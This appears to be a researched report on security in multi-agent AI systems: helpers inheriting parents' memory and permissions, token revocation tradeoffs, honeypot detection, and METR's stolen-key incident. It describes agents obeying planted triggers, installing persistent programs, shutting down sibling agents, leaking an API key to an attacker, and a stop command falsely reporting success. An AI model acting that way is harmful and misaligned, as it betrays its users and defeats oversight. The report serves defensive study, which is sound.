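OpenClaw agents pass on even more to the helpers they create. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found in *When Child Inherits* that a helper can receive its parent's chat history, instruction files and login profiles. By default, it can also use nearly all the tools, including the one that runs commands on the computer.

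The researchers demonstrated the consequences with harmless examples. They told a main agent to read out a file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then had it create a helper to tell jokes about history. When they used the word in a message to the helper, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule. Another helper obeyed an instruction to run a disguised program and make it start at every login. In a third demonstration, a helper that reported Bitcoin prices shut down a second helper on request, which only their parent should have been able to do.

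Cai and colleagues reproduced these flaws with models from five other companies, which suggests that OpenClaw, rather than any one model, causes them. They don't report how often each attack succeeds. They typed the instructions directly into the helpers' sessions, so they tested what an attacker can do after getting in but not how easy it is to get in.

A helper receives a copy of its parent's memory when it is created, and nothing updates that copy. If Sam's agent opens a poisoned invitation and then creates helpers, the malicious text stays in the helpers, and perhaps in their helpers too, even after Sam removes it from the agent. Cai and colleagues derive this from how OpenClaw copies memory. Their experiment on this subject tested a milder problem, in which the main agent recorded a file as safe while a helper was overwriting it.

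Outdated memory can cause mistakes even without an attacker. In experiments reported in *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), some smaller models did worse when they inherited the parent's whole conversation. A child agent may act on a conclusion that its parent has since dropped, even when it has the correct evidence.

Two other programs, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each helper with a prepared set of instructions for its role, so less passes from parent to helper. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the programs having fewer features, and warn that adding features could bring the problem back. They propose giving each helper a fixed list of tools that can't exceed its parent's, and only the memories its role requires. Someone would first have to label the memories correctly. For harmful text that has already spread, they propose a shared log of withdrawn memories that every helper checks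 before it acts.

### Why cancelling is harder than granting

Sam can grant a permission by giving one agent a token, which the agent then shows to each service it uses. To cancel the permission, he has to tell every service that might accept the token, because a thief who holds it won't tell them it has been cancelled.

Sam also has to know which tokens exist. An orchestrator that creates all the agents can keep a list of them. In a swarm, any agent may create others, perhaps on another company's computers, and he may never learn that the nine lowest agents exist. Tokens are easier to find if they record their parents. Patil's service marks a token and all its descendants as cancelled together, which took 0.009 milliseconds for a chain of two. That time presumably covers updating the service's own records, but not getting the update to anyone else.

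An agent may also get the same permission from two parents. Suppose two of Sam's helpers use a time-zone agent, and each gives it access to the calendar. If Sam cancels one helper, the time-zone agent may still need access to work for the other. VERA, a design described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path of permission remains valid. This protects the remaining helper's work, but if the cancelled helper had passed on a prompt injection, the infected time-zone agent also keeps its access.

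Stopping the agent itself is a separate step, and it doesn't always work. In the tests reported in *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed a background task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its tasks properly, and Gemini CLI had no stop command. Sam also can't take back appointments that an agent has already read and copied.

### A thousand agents and a five-minute delay

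A service can find out whether a token has been cancelled by asking the issuer each time an agent uses the token, or by regularly downloading a list of cancelled tokens. The issuer can also make tokens expire so quickly that nobody has to cancel them, and refuse to renew the ones it no longer trusts.

Suppose 1,000 agents, each with its own token, send the calendar service one request per second each. If the service checks the token with the issuer on every request, the issuer has to handle 1,000 checks per second, but a cancelled token stops working almost immediately.

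To reduce the traffic, the service can cache each answer for five minutes. It then makes about 1,000 lookups every five minutes, or 3.3 a second, which is 300 times fewer. But if the issuer cancels a stolen token just after a lookup, the service keeps accepting it for almost five minutes. At one request per second, the thief gets up to 300 more requests, and about 150 on average if the cancellation comes at a random moment. If all 1,000 agents are infected and the issuer cancels every token, the service may accept up to 300,000 requests before the cached answers expire. A thief who sends 100 requests a second could make 30,000 with a single token, so the service also needs to limit how fast each agent can send requests.

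The table compares the methods. The row for the list assumes 20 services that each download it every five minutes:

| Method | Longest delay | Messages to the issuer in five minutes | If nobody can reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup for every request | Almost none | 300,000 | The service has to refuse everyone or accept everyone |
| Lookup with a five-minute cache | 5 minutes | 1,000 | The same choice, once the stored answers run out |
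| Downloaded list | 5 minutes | 20 | Agents carry on, but so do thieves whose tokens were cancelled after the last download |
| Tokens that last five minutes | 5 minutes | 1,000 | Every agent loses access within five minutes |

Traffic for the list depends on the number of services, not the number of agents, so the list uses the least traffic when there are few services. It loses this advantage in a swarm whose agents answer one another's requests, because each of the 1,000 agents is then also a service that must download the list.

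Since three of the methods have the same maximum delay, the choice between them may depend on how they behave during a network failure. An attacker who can block the issuer can keep a cancelled token working if services rely on a list, or stop the whole swarm if tokens last only five minutes.

Patil would decide how often to check an agent's permission by how much harm the action could do. His system checks with the central service before every deletion or message to an outsider, checks only at intervals when an agent reads private data, and reviews access to public data afterwards. Sam's helpers could then search the calendar with a cached permission, but would need a fresh check to send an invitation. If agents can't reach the central service, he suggests that they keep using cached permissions for a limited time and mark everything they do for later review. He also simulated three copies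 of the service, two of which had to sign each token. The system kept issuing tokens after losing one copy and correctly stopped issuing them after losing two.

Even when anyone can verify a token's signature, the system still has to check whether the token has been cancelled. In *AgentCap*, a service can verify a token's contents without contacting the issuer, but a gateway checks for cancellation and how many calls remain.

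Delays can also add up along a chain if agents issue tokens to their helpers without asking the issuer. Suppose every new token lasts five minutes, and Sam cancels his agent's permission just after it renews its token. The agent can create a helper in the last second of its five minutes, and that helper can do the same, so access continues for 15 minutes. *AgentCap* doesn't let a child's token outlast its parent's, so access would end within five minutes.

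### Three attackers cut off one at a time

These methods work only after somebody notices that an agent should lose its access. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested automatic detection with bait. He built a mock records service with a page that appeared to leak a secret key. The key was fake, and no honest agent needed it. If an agent used the key, the service cut that agent off for 15 minutes.

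In the main swarm test, on 14 November 2026, five hostile agents and one legitimate agent used the service, each with its own signed identity. Three of the hostile agents took the fake key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service gave it to them. The service refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. If all six had shared one credential, the first cut-off would have locked out the legitimate agent too.

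Those times mainly measure how long the agents took to use the bait, because the service cut each one off at its first attempt. The service itself can react much faster. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a decoy, and the service refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests in the same test. Ghifiardi timed the refusal only once, so the test doesn't show how much the time varies.

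The swarm test is weak evidence that the bait protected the records. It was a single run with a small model (9.7 billion parameters), and all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that didn't exist, so they would have failed anyway. Ghifiardi also doesn't describe the attackers exchanging messages. Agents in a coordinated swarm could warn each other about the bait after the first agent was lost.

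His other runs also had problems. In one, the hostile agents ran out of time before the service revoked any of them. In another, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose the one that seemed to have leaked, and the service cut it off. An owner who relies on bait will therefore sometimes lock out an honest agent, which is a good reason to make the first cut-off temporary.

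In a larger experiment with single agents, a small model stole the records in all 20 trials when there was no defence. Closing the leak reduced the thefts to zero. Adding bait as well prevented no further thefts, but it identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 trials.

### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

METR (2026), the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reports a theft from its own staff that was detected very slowly. In March 2026, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to require a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could talk to the agents.

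An attacker found the server, probably by searching lists of new websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for the key it used to access its AI model, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also installed a login key for the server so they could return. Over three weeks, use of the stolen key consumed about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had donated to METR. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information.

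Staff didn't notice because METR's evaluations normally use huge, irregular numbers of tokens and often produce strange error messages. The usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits. Since METR wasn't paying, it received no bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

If the thief spent at a steady rate, the theft cost about $20 a minute. A five-minute delay in cancelling the key would have cost about $100, so nearly all the loss came from the time it took to notice the theft. A limit on total use, like the limit on calls in an *AgentCap* token, could have stopped the thief even if nobody had noticed. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

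A key that expired every day might not have helped, because the attacker could have logged in to the server and taken the next one. METR shut down the server, replaced every credential on it, and wiped the researcher's laptop.
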